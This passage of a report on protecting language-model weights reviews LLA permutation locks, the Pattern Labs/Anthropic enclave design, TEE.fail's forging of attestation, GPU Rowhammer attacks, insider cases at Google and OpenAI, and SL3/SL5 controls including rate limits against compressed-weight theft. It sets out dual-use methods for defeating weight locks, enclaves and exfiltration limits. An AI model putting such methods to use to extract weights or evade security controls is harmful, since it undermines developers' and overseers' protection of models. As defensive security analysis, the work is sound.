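HPNN, the 2020 lock that flipped signs inside a special chip, avoided that problem by never giving the customer a readable key. Li, Zhao and colleagues, who recovered the keys of one version of HPNN in 2024, have since designed a replacement for language models, *LLA* (2025). In their tests, using a wrong key with HPNN usually made a language model only slightly worse, because a model with billions of weights can tolerate many small errors. They therefore looked for a few places where errors do the most damage.

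A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Part of each block, the feed-forward network, expands the numbers that represent a token into a longer list, applies an activation function, and combines the results back into a short list. LLA shuffles some of the values in one block's long list. The developer rearranges the weights that multiply those values to match the correct shuffle, so that shuffle leaves the model's answers unchanged.

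Suppose four values in the list are 5, 0, 2 and 1, and their weights are 1, 3, 2 and 4. The correct sum is 5 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 13. If the secret shuffle puts the values in the order 2, 5, 1, 0, the developer stores the weights as 2, 1, 4, 3. A licensed chip shuffles the values and still gets 13. An ordinary chip leaves the values in their original order, multiplies them by the wrong weights and gets 21.

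Small switches inside the chip shuffle the values. One key bit controls each switch, which either lets two values pass straight through or swaps them. A group of 16 values needs 56 switches, so 7,168 key bits can protect 2,048 neurons. Li and colleagues calculated that this adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation. That figure is based on arithmetic operations and excludes the cost of designing and making the chip.

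To choose the neurons, LLA looks for those that contribute most to outliers, a small number of unusually large values on which language models depend heavily. But if only a few neurons matter, an attacker only has to put those few back in the right places. LLA therefore mixes the protected values together before the shuffle, so that each has a similar effect on the output. The whole calculation is

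*Y* = σ(*XW*₁*P*) *RK* (*K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*W*₂)

where *X* is the input, σ is the activation function, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two tables of weights. *P* moves the chosen neurons to the front, *R* mixes their values, and *K* is the secret shuffle. The matrices marked with ᵀ undo *P*, *R* and *K*, so with the right key the output *Y* is the same as in the unlocked model.

Li and colleagues tested this on four language models from the Minitron family, with about 4 or 8 billion weights each. A wrong key made all of them unusable. They then simulated an attacker who has the locked weights, can query a working copy, and uses the difference between the two models' outputs to search for the shuffle. The attacker put up to 86% of the protected neurons back in the right place when LLA protected 256 of them, but no more than 38% when it protected 8,192. When the researchers replaced the shuffles with HPNN's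 sign flips, the attacker recovered every key bit for one of the models.

Shuffling is an improvement on flipping signs, but each attack had only two hours on a workstation with one graphics processor. Even RAND's opportunistic professional (OC2) could spend far longer. An attacker may not need the key. Li and colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power could use distillation to train a replacement for the whole protected block. All the other blocks are in the file in plaintext. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the replacement would cost, so nobody knows whether a patient hobbyist could train one or whether it would take a state's resources.

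If the developer built its model on a public one, the attacker could try an easier attack, replacing the locked block with the same block from the public model. The replacement should fit because both blocks take in and return the same kind of numbers. The attacker would lose only the changes that the developer's fine-tuning made to that block. Li and colleagues didn't test this either.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed how much a public original can help an attacker. They studied systems that do a small part of the computation in an enclave on the customer's device and send the heavy multiplication to an untrusted graphics processor. The enclave first disguises the weights by shuffling columns, rescaling them or adding a mask, then corrects the results that come back. These disguises leave much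 of the pattern within each column intact, so an attacker can match the columns to those of the public model.

The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study also watched the device through several changes of key and queried the model to collect labelled data, typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set. This was enough to build close substitutes for models of up to 1.5 billion weights behind several published protections. The result shows that a disguise can look much safer than it is when tests ignore the public original. It doesn't prove that LLA would fail, because the study did not include an attack on LLA, which mixes values as well as shuffling them.

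### Enforcing a licence and preventing misuse

All three 2025 designs are mainly meant to protect a company's property, and imperfect protection can be worth paying for. If a company licenses a medical model to 100 hospitals and one of them copies the weights, the company loses that hospital's fees but the other 99 keep paying. Most hospitals would never attack the software, because they have contracts and reputations to protect. For them, a licence check prevents careless copying and makes deliberate copying hard to pass off as a mistake. A developer trying to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals can't accept the same failure rate, because a single copy could end up on a public forum.

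The designs also help, to different degrees, when somebody loses a file, for example on a stolen laptop. Whoever finds a fully encrypted CryptoTensors file can't read any of the weights. A file locked with Re-Key-Free leaves most of the weights readable, and LLA hides the correct arrangement of just one block. If the laptop also contains the key, or the chip that holds it, the finder may be able to run the model like any customer.

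With CryptoTensors, the key service can revoke a customer's access by refusing to release the master key the next time the customer loads the model. Revocation works mainly on customers who haven't prepared for it, because a customer who has saved the key or the decrypted weights can keep using the model.

With Re-Key-Free, the owner can stop sending new keys. Wang and colleagues wrote that changing the key after each update prevents anyone from using an exposed key on later versions. But the updates never alter the frozen weights, so a former customer can write an old key into the newest file and restore the old version exactly, losing only the later improvements.

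Li and colleagues describe a chip containing the LLA key as a licence for all of the model owner's current and future services. This is convenient for customers but makes it difficult to revoke one customer's access. To do that, the owner would have to give each chip its own key and lock a separate copy of the model for each.

A customer with a valid licence can also misuse the model. A licence policy can check which machine is loading the model, but not what the customer will ask it to do. The developer can't monitor this customer any more than it could monitor a thief, and under CryptoTensors the customer can remove the model's refusals as easily as a thief could.

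LLA could make this last step harder, but the shuffle alone would not. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the licensed chip. If a real chip enforced this by accepting only weights signed by the developer, a customer who fine-tuned the refusals away could not run the altered model on it. To run that model properly on another chip, the customer would have to defeat the lock. The customer could still use the unaltered model for any harmful request it failed to refuse.

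## Running the model inside a hardware enclave

Like most locked models, a model in an enclave is readable in memory while it runs, but the hardware blocks everything else on the machine from accessing that memory, including the operating system and an administrator with full rights. It also disables the debugging tools an administrator would normally use to inspect a running program.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a detailed public reference design for running a language model inside a hardware enclave, along with a long list of ways the design could fail. Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.

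### Three parties

In this design, the model owner has the weights, the data owner (the user) sends prompts and receives answers, and the service provider, usually a cloud company, supplies the machines. The model owner doesn't want the cloud company to be able to copy the weights, the user may not want the model owner or the cloud company to read the prompts, and the cloud company wants to show both of them that it can do neither. A system can hide the weights, the prompts or both.

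Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This could be an intruder who has taken over the running server or a cloud employee with administrator rights. Such an attacker is far stronger than the one in the CryptoTensors paper, who had only the encrypted file.

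One use they suggest is installing a model on a customer's own premises without sharing it with the customer, as in the hospital example. The physical attacks described below affect this use most.

### From encrypted storage to computation

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server. Before uploading the weights, it encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves a key management system. It can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage.

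The enclave also needs a program to load and run the model. This loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. The developer and the cloud company can read its source code and check that it uses the weights only to answer prompts. They then record its measurement, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) that changes if anyone alters the program.

When the server starts, ordinary software on it launches the enclave and gives it one narrow channel to the outside. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights, and then has to obtain the data key:

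1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
2. The hardware produces an attestation document containing the loader's measurement and the public key, and signs it.
3. The key management system checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the developer approved.
4. If both are correct, the system encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
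5. The enclave decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and starts answering prompts.

The server passes these messages along but can't read the data key. If an intruder swaps the loader for a version that saves the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key management system refuses the request. This arrangement depends on attestation, because an attacker who could forge a convincing document in step 2 would receive the data key in step 4.

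The location of the key management system matters almost as much. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could use it to get around the enclave. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's access policy to include themselves, and decrypt the weights without ever accessing the enclave.

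A developer can avoid this by running the key system on its own machine, but then it has to secure the connection and write its own attestation checks, which is hard to do correctly. It can also generate and keep the key inside the enclave, as the RAND report effectively requires for SL4 and SL5, but some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

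### Extending the enclave to the AI chip

Large models run mainly on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many multiplications at once. An enclave on the server's main processor doesn't automatically cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare accelerators that have their own enclave features with accelerators that a designer connects ("bridges") to the processor's enclave.

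| Arrangement | How the weights reach the accelerator | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Native support, accelerator only | They stay encrypted until they arrive, and only the accelerator can get the key | The accelerator's enclave |
| Native support with a processor enclave | The processor's enclave decrypts them, then encrypts them again for the accelerator | Both enclaves |
| Bridged, with access limited by hardware | They travel unencrypted to an accelerator that only the processor's enclave can use | The processor's enclave and an unencrypted connection |
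| Bridged, with a whole virtual machine as the enclave | They travel unencrypted to an accelerator that belongs to the virtual machine | The same, plus the virtual machine's operating system and services |

They warn that bridging is not fully secure, partly because someone might learn about the data from the unencrypted connection. Nvidia's H100 supports enclaves natively. In current systems, the GPU works with a processor enclave made by Intel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested one such system.

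Asad and Grunseid write that the weights remain encrypted the whole time, even in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding how a model is laid out in that memory, says instead that the weights are stored there in plaintext, because decrypting them at every access would slow the chip down too much, and that the chip only controls which programs may read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the data as unencrypted in the accelerator's private memory, so the *CloakLM* account is probably right.

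The largest models need several accelerators, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the connections between them out of scope. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, dealt with this by giving one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the newer Blackwell B300 lets several customers share the connecting network, each with its own set of one, two, four or eight GPUs. A customer can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the network is working. The attestation doesn't yet cover the program that manages the network or the tables that route traffic through it, so the customer has to trust the cloud company for those.

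### The risks the designers list

Some of the risks in the paper come from parts that every such system relies on. The processor, the accelerator or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) may have a flaw. A supplier may ship hardware that someone has tampered with. An attacker may steal the key that signs attestation documents. A future computer may break the encryption, so an attacker can steal the encrypted weights now and store them until they can be decrypted.

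Other risks come from mistakes in building the system. An operator might leave the enclave in debug mode, which lets an attacker watch it. The loader might contain a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a specially crafted message. If attackers compromise the computers that compile the loader, they can add code that leaks the weights, and the key management system will accept the altered loader because its measurement is the approved one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want each party to compile the same source code separately and check that the resulting programs are identical.

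An old loader can be dangerous too. Suppose the developer finds a security hole in version 1 and replaces it with version 2, but forgets to remove version 1 from the key system's approved list. An attacker can then start version 1, pass attestation because it is still approved, and use the hole to steal the weights.

The paper covers only inference, which means running a finished model, and not training, fine-tuning or interpretability research, all of which need access to the weights. It also warns that an insecure backup could defeat the design. The weights usually exist in plaintext on the developer's machines before anyone encrypts them for the enclave. The developer could destroy those copies afterwards or also train the model inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention both options for SL4 and SL5 models but don't give details of either.

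### TEE.fail: forging the attestation

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can steal the signing key that attestation depends on. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the data passing through. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

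The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to memory, so the interposer records only encrypted blocks. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted block. An observer can therefore tell when a block repeats, even without being able to read it.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a document, the processor picks a secret random number *k* and uses each group of a few bits to select an entry from a table of precomputed values. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary that matched encrypted blocks to entries in the table. If the groups are four bits long, for instance, and the processor uses the block for entry 5, the next four bits of *k* are 0101. Repeating this for every group reveals all of *k*.

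The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which the processor calculates so that

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *z* is a hash of the document, *d* is the private signing key and *n* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to find the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*.

One signature is enough to recover the private key if *k* is known. Real keys are enormous numbers, but small ones show how the calculation works. If *n* = 23, *r* = 3, *s* = 5, *z* = 4 and *k* = 5, then *sk* − *z* is 21. The inverse of 3 is 8, because 3 × 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Multiplying 21 by 8 gives 168, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, so the private key is 7.

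Intel's system used the stolen key to authenticate a particular processor, which was fully up to date. With the key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign a statement that any program was running in a genuine Intel enclave. They also extracted signing keys from a program running in an enclave on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature designed to hide encrypted data from the operator's software.

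The attack takes three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), but it requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. The interposer captures only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled the enclave's timing so they could record at the right moment. A cloud technician may have only physical access and a remote hacker only control of the operating system, but someone who owns the server has both.

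The attack also made Nvidia's GPU attestation unreliable, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explained that a GPU's attestation report isn't tied to the virtual machine using it. Chuang and colleagues could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside their forged Intel document. They used this method to run two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, with no enclave protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

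### What TEE.fail means for weights

Chuang and colleagues did not report stealing any model's weights or reading a GPU's memory. Their dictionary method wouldn't easily do either. It works when the attacker can guess the possible contents of a block, as with a table of 16 entries, but a 16-byte block holding eight weights has about 10^38 possible values. The interposer is also attached to the processor's memory, whereas the weights are mostly in the GPU's.

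The forged attestation is the greater danger to weights. Suppose an attacker has stolen the encrypted files from cloud storage. They buy a server with the right Intel processor, extract its key at home, and send the developer's key management system a forged attestation containing their own public key. If the system accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, it sends back the data key, and the attacker can decrypt the weights on any computer without entering the developer's data centre. If the system also requires a GPU report, the attacker can borrow one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this complete theft, but Chuang and colleagues demonstrated steps in it, and the key release follows the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design.

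The developer can block this route by refusing to release the key to unfamiliar processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors in secure buildings, or some other check that the machine is in a trusted cloud. They write that several blockchain projects are already adding such checks. An attacker would then have to tamper with a listed machine inside a guarded data centre, which is much harder than buying a machine. This won't protect a model on a customer's premises, because the customer has the approved machine and can open it.

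The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists another attack, HyperTheft, in a timeline of enclave flaws as a 2024 method of extracting model weights through ciphertext side channels. These channels unintentionally reveal information through the pattern of changes in encrypted memory. Weights can therefore leak this way, as well as the keys exposed by TEE.fail. A large language model on a GPU is still a different target, because watching the processor's memory doesn't reveal the calculations inside the GPU.

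### The chipmakers' replies

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected platforms and says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia's GPUs depend on these processors for part of their protection, and a 2026 draft security standard, discussed below, notes that commercial threat models for AI chips also exclude physical attacks.

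Intel had taken this position a few weeks earlier, when researchers published two similar attacks on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap read encrypted data in much the same way as TEE.fail, while Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to let the attacker read and change protected data. Intel recommended an integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as extra protection against the redirection. That mode doesn't help much against TEE.fail, which only needs to read the encrypted data. Intel also told customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust, and said platform owners can use certificates to prove which machines are theirs.

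Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't fix the deterministic encryption in existing processors. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and making the encryption nondeterministic for that much memory is still a research problem.

Schneier rejected the chipmakers' excuse, arguing that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this threat. Companies do often advertise them that way, and a customer told not to worry about trusting the cloud company will reasonably assume that this includes the people who look after its servers. But the chipmakers' technical documents never promised this, and Intel's notice cites one from 2021. For weights, the RAND report settles the question, because it requires enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to protect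 against physical attacks. By the makers' own account, Intel's and AMD's enclaves don't fully meet that requirement.

Research on attestation has the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs to prove facts about large models, explicitly does not cover attacks on the memory connection or attackers who swap one GPU for another.

### New attacks on GPU memory

GPU memory holds the weights in plaintext, so keeping them secret depends on the controls over who may read that memory. Several recent attacks target those controls. *PAGE404* (2026), which describes a way to break the isolation between GPU programs, cites three others from 2026: GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer. All three build on Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

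GeForge uses these flips to forge page tables, the GPU's records of which parts of memory belong to which program. A program with a forged page table could read another program's memory. GPUBreach uses flipped bits to gain higher privileges.

These attacks don't show that anyone can already steal weights from an enclave. GeForge and GDDRHammer target GDDR memory, which is common in gaming and workstation cards, while Nvidia's data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. In confidential mode the GPU works for one customer's enclave at a time, so the attacker would first have to get malicious code past the loader. But if someone did, flipping a few bits might be enough to expose the weights, since there is no encryption left to break.

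### The cost in speed, and who uses enclaves

The best recent measurements put the performance overhead of running a model in an enclave at a few percent, which is lower than it once seemed. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off.

| Task | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts with a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
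| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering prompts with poorly configured software | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The large difference between good and bad configurations comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one artificial test, one step of text generation needed 181 instructions, and confidential mode increased its duration from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, the increase was only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

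Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in a low figure, but they describe their methods in detail and report bad results as well as good ones. They didn't measure how long it takes to start the enclave or complete attestation, and they assumed the enclave was secure. *The Serialized Bridge* likewise reports that inference on the older Hopper chips runs at close to normal speed when it is mostly computation. For most services that answer prompts, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the weights outside an enclave.

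There is much less public evidence that the leading developers have put their weights inside an enclave. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all rent enclaves to customers, and Unmitigated Risk dates Google's announcement of confidential computing clusters with H100 GPUs to May 2025. The existence of these products doesn't show how Google protects its own Gemini models, or whether other developers use the service for theirs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the three clouds provide some of the guarantees their design needs, but they don't say Claude's weights run in an enclave on any of them.

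### What the hardware still lacks for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers staff and networks as well as hardware. In the draft, a "weight enclave" is an isolated network in a secure building, much larger than an enclave on a chip. The draft requires accelerators inside that network to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server or physically attacks the chip.

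Current accelerators fall short in several ways. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on an enclave in the server's main processor both to protect the memory and to verify the code. TEE.fail exploited this dependence by using a forged document from the processor to make a borrowed GPU report believable. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory, prove its own identity, and check other accelerators directly before exchanging data with them. The weights would then arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them, as in the first arrangement in the table above.

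They also want protection against tampering wherever the accelerator holds data in plaintext, including in the circuits that do the calculations. A chip might erase its memory when it detects that someone has opened it. Chipmakers would also have to guard against tampering during manufacturing, since a hidden flaw added at the factory could bypass the other protections. Before accepting a delivery, the developer would test a sample of the chips to confirm that the server can't read their memory and that they reject unsigned code.

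Signed code can still be misused. Suppose the developer has approved one operation that copies data within the accelerator's memory and another that sends finished answers to the server. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the order of operations could copy some weights into the space reserved for answers, then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

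Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, verifies the sequence of tasks on the accelerator and doesn't require the developer to trust the main processor. A developer could also combine many small operations into a few large ones and check that no sequence of them can leak data. This wouldn't require new chips, but it would make the software more complicated. Closing the other gaps does require new hardware, which takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to negotiate with chipmakers while the designs can still change.

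### Which attackers an enclave stops

An enclave provides real security beyond encrypted storage, mainly against people who control the server's software but can't touch the hardware.

| Attacker | With encrypted storage only | With a well-built enclave as well |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Can't read the weights | Can't read the weights |
| Intruder in control of the server's operating system | Copies the weights from memory | Needs a flaw in the hardware or the loader |
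| Cloud administrator without physical access | Copies the weights from memory | Needs such a flaw, or control of the key management system |
| Person who can change the key policy or approve a new loader | Obtains the key | Obtains the key |
| Person with physical access and control of the operating system | Copies the weights from memory | Can forge attestation, and may then obtain the key |
| Developer's employee with a plaintext copy | Copies the weights | Copies the weights |
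| Customer with an ordinary account | Can misuse the model | Can misuse the model |

The improvement in the second and third rows matters because those attackers defeated nearly all the software locks. A criminal group that breaks into a server through an unpatched program would have to find another weakness, probably in a much smaller and better-inspected piece of software. In RAND's terms, the enclave should help most against professional hackers and crime syndicates (OC2 and OC3) working remotely. A state (OC4 or OC5) has more ways around it and could pay a technician, tamper with a delivery of chips, or use a stock of undisclosed hardware flaws.

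RAND's weakest attacker could afford TEE.fail's equipment but would lack the skill and access the attack requires. The attack is hard to carry out when the model runs in a guarded data centre with a key system that accepts only known machines. When the model runs on the customer's own premises, the enclave is more like the licence checks in CryptoTensors. It will stop customers who have only software skills, but not one who is prepared to open the server.

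An enclave also means that an attacker gains less by tricking or bribing the staff who maintain the servers, and more by targeting those who manage the keys or approve the loader. The researchers who train and study the model may still have the weights in plaintext.

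## Insiders who can already reach the weights

Some employees need the weights to do their jobs. Researchers train and study the model, engineers keep it running, and administrators manage the encryption keys. When one of them requests access to an encrypted file, the key management system checks their permission and decrypts it. That check can't distinguish someone fixing a fault from someone making a copy to sell. Encryption keeps out people without permission, so its value against insiders depends on how many people have permission and what each of them can do alone.

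RAND's list of security controls for AI puts encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff in the same entry. Against insiders, the restriction matters more. If 200 employees can request decryption, an attacker has 200 people to bribe, threaten or trick. Cutting that number to 20 gives the attacker fewer chances and makes it practical for the company to watch those employees closely, though each of them can still take all the weights.

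### When one person's permission isn't enough

A company can divide the key so that nobody holds all of it, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks another number at random, such as 5, and calculates 7 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. It gives the results (12, 17 and 22) to three custodians, one each. Any two custodians can recover the key. For example, the first two results differ by 5, and subtracting 5 from 12 gives 7. One custodian alone can't do this, because 12 could also be 6 + 6 or 3 + 9. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, so a single share fits every possible key equally well. If one custodian falls ill or loses a share, the other two can still unlock the weights.

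If the custodians combine their shares on someone's laptop, its owner could save the key and later use it without the others. It is safer to combine the shares inside an enclave or a similar protected device, which uses the key without revealing it to anyone.

An insider can also steal the weights through a program that is allowed to read them. For example, an engineer who maintains the software that runs the model could add a few lines that write a copy of the weights to a disk. Once two custodians approve the software's start-up and the enclave loads the weights, the added code copies them without the engineer ever touching the key. To prevent this, a second person has to review every change before the company signs the program, and the enclave has to refuse unsigned programs. The same rule has to cover backup and debugging tools, since the thief needs only one program that can read weights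 and write files.

Requiring a second person's approval can make an insider attack much less likely. As a rough example, suppose 20 people have access and each has a 1% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%, and the chance that at least two do is about 1.7%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because an attacker who has recruited one custodian will look for another, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder.

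### Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on Google's AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another.

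The documents described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. These are designs for the machines that train and run models. The department didn't list any weights among the stolen secrets.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former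 Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Encrypting Google's disks would not have stopped Ding, because his job gave him access to confidential information and he copied it over about a year. NDTV Profit also relayed a report that while Ding was promoting his company in China, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Badge logs can't confirm where an employee is, because someone else may be using the badge.

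The OpenAI case is still before the courts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the company's security team found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September 2026 in a conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

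Prosecutors allege that the engineer asked AI chatbots how to build the recorder and encrypt its memory card. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that a bag left in another room held a similar device, his wallet and his identification. OpenAI fired him. It said in October that it had no indication at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer has denied any foreign plot.

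In November, prosecutors also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential files, and was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI made its statement about the weights before these allegations, which no court has tested yet.

Two cases are too few to show that insiders prefer documents to weights, and companies may not disclose every theft they discover. People with legitimate access have leaked weights, as the customer's employee did with Mistral's model. But the Google and OpenAI cases involve information that is much harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short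 conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Weights are one large file, which a company can keep in a few guarded places.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

On the scale from RAND's 2024 report, SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls for meeting that goal, which address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use.

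RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months, far less than the years that SL5 would take. The shorter timeline is a design goal, not a record of how long any company took.

In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading AI companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind. These were her personal impressions, and the companies don't publish the information needed to check them.

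### A separate network for the weights

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to reduce the number of people and programs that need the weights. Their SL5 draft describes a network for training, research and internal use of models, with no connection to outside networks. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models and the software that needs direct access to them. A researcher who needs only the model's answers sends a prompt from outside the enclave and gets text back, much as a customer does through an API.

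Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model or study its weights has to write the program elsewhere and submit it for testing and signing. This would stop the engineer who adds three extra lines of code, as long as the testers notice them.

Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one has to be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing this by dividing keys, as in the example above, or with software that requires several approvals. Two authorised people must also be present in the rooms at all times, so anyone hiding a recorder there would have to do it in front of a colleague. Everyone else needs an escort, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

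The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels:

| Level | Examples of what the company requires |
|---|---|
| 1, basic company access | A confidentiality agreement and new background checks every 18 months |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and their references, and notice of travel |
| 5, weight custodians | New checks every 13 months, intensive monitoring of their work on the protected systems, and restrictions after they leave |

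Staff at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Ding's roles at Chinese companies would probably have broken the level 3 rules. But he hid them from Google, and a rule that relies on self-reporting mostly catches honest employees. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private employers can investigate only so far, and they leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

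### Limiting how fast data can leave

Even if the vetting, the monitoring and the second person all fail, the thief still has to move a very large file. The SL5 draft therefore requires hardware that limits how much data can leave a weight enclave each second, whether or not anyone has noticed the theft.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, it takes 18.5 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice the theft.

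But the thief can shrink the file first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and many people run models at that precision on their own computers. Copying it then takes less than five days on the slower link.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress the weights much further, because a thief doesn't need to unpack them as quickly as a company serving customers does. By accepting slower unpacking, they made models 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. The table applies those figures to the same 2-terabyte model.

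| Compression | Size of the copy | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 4 times | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100 times | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |

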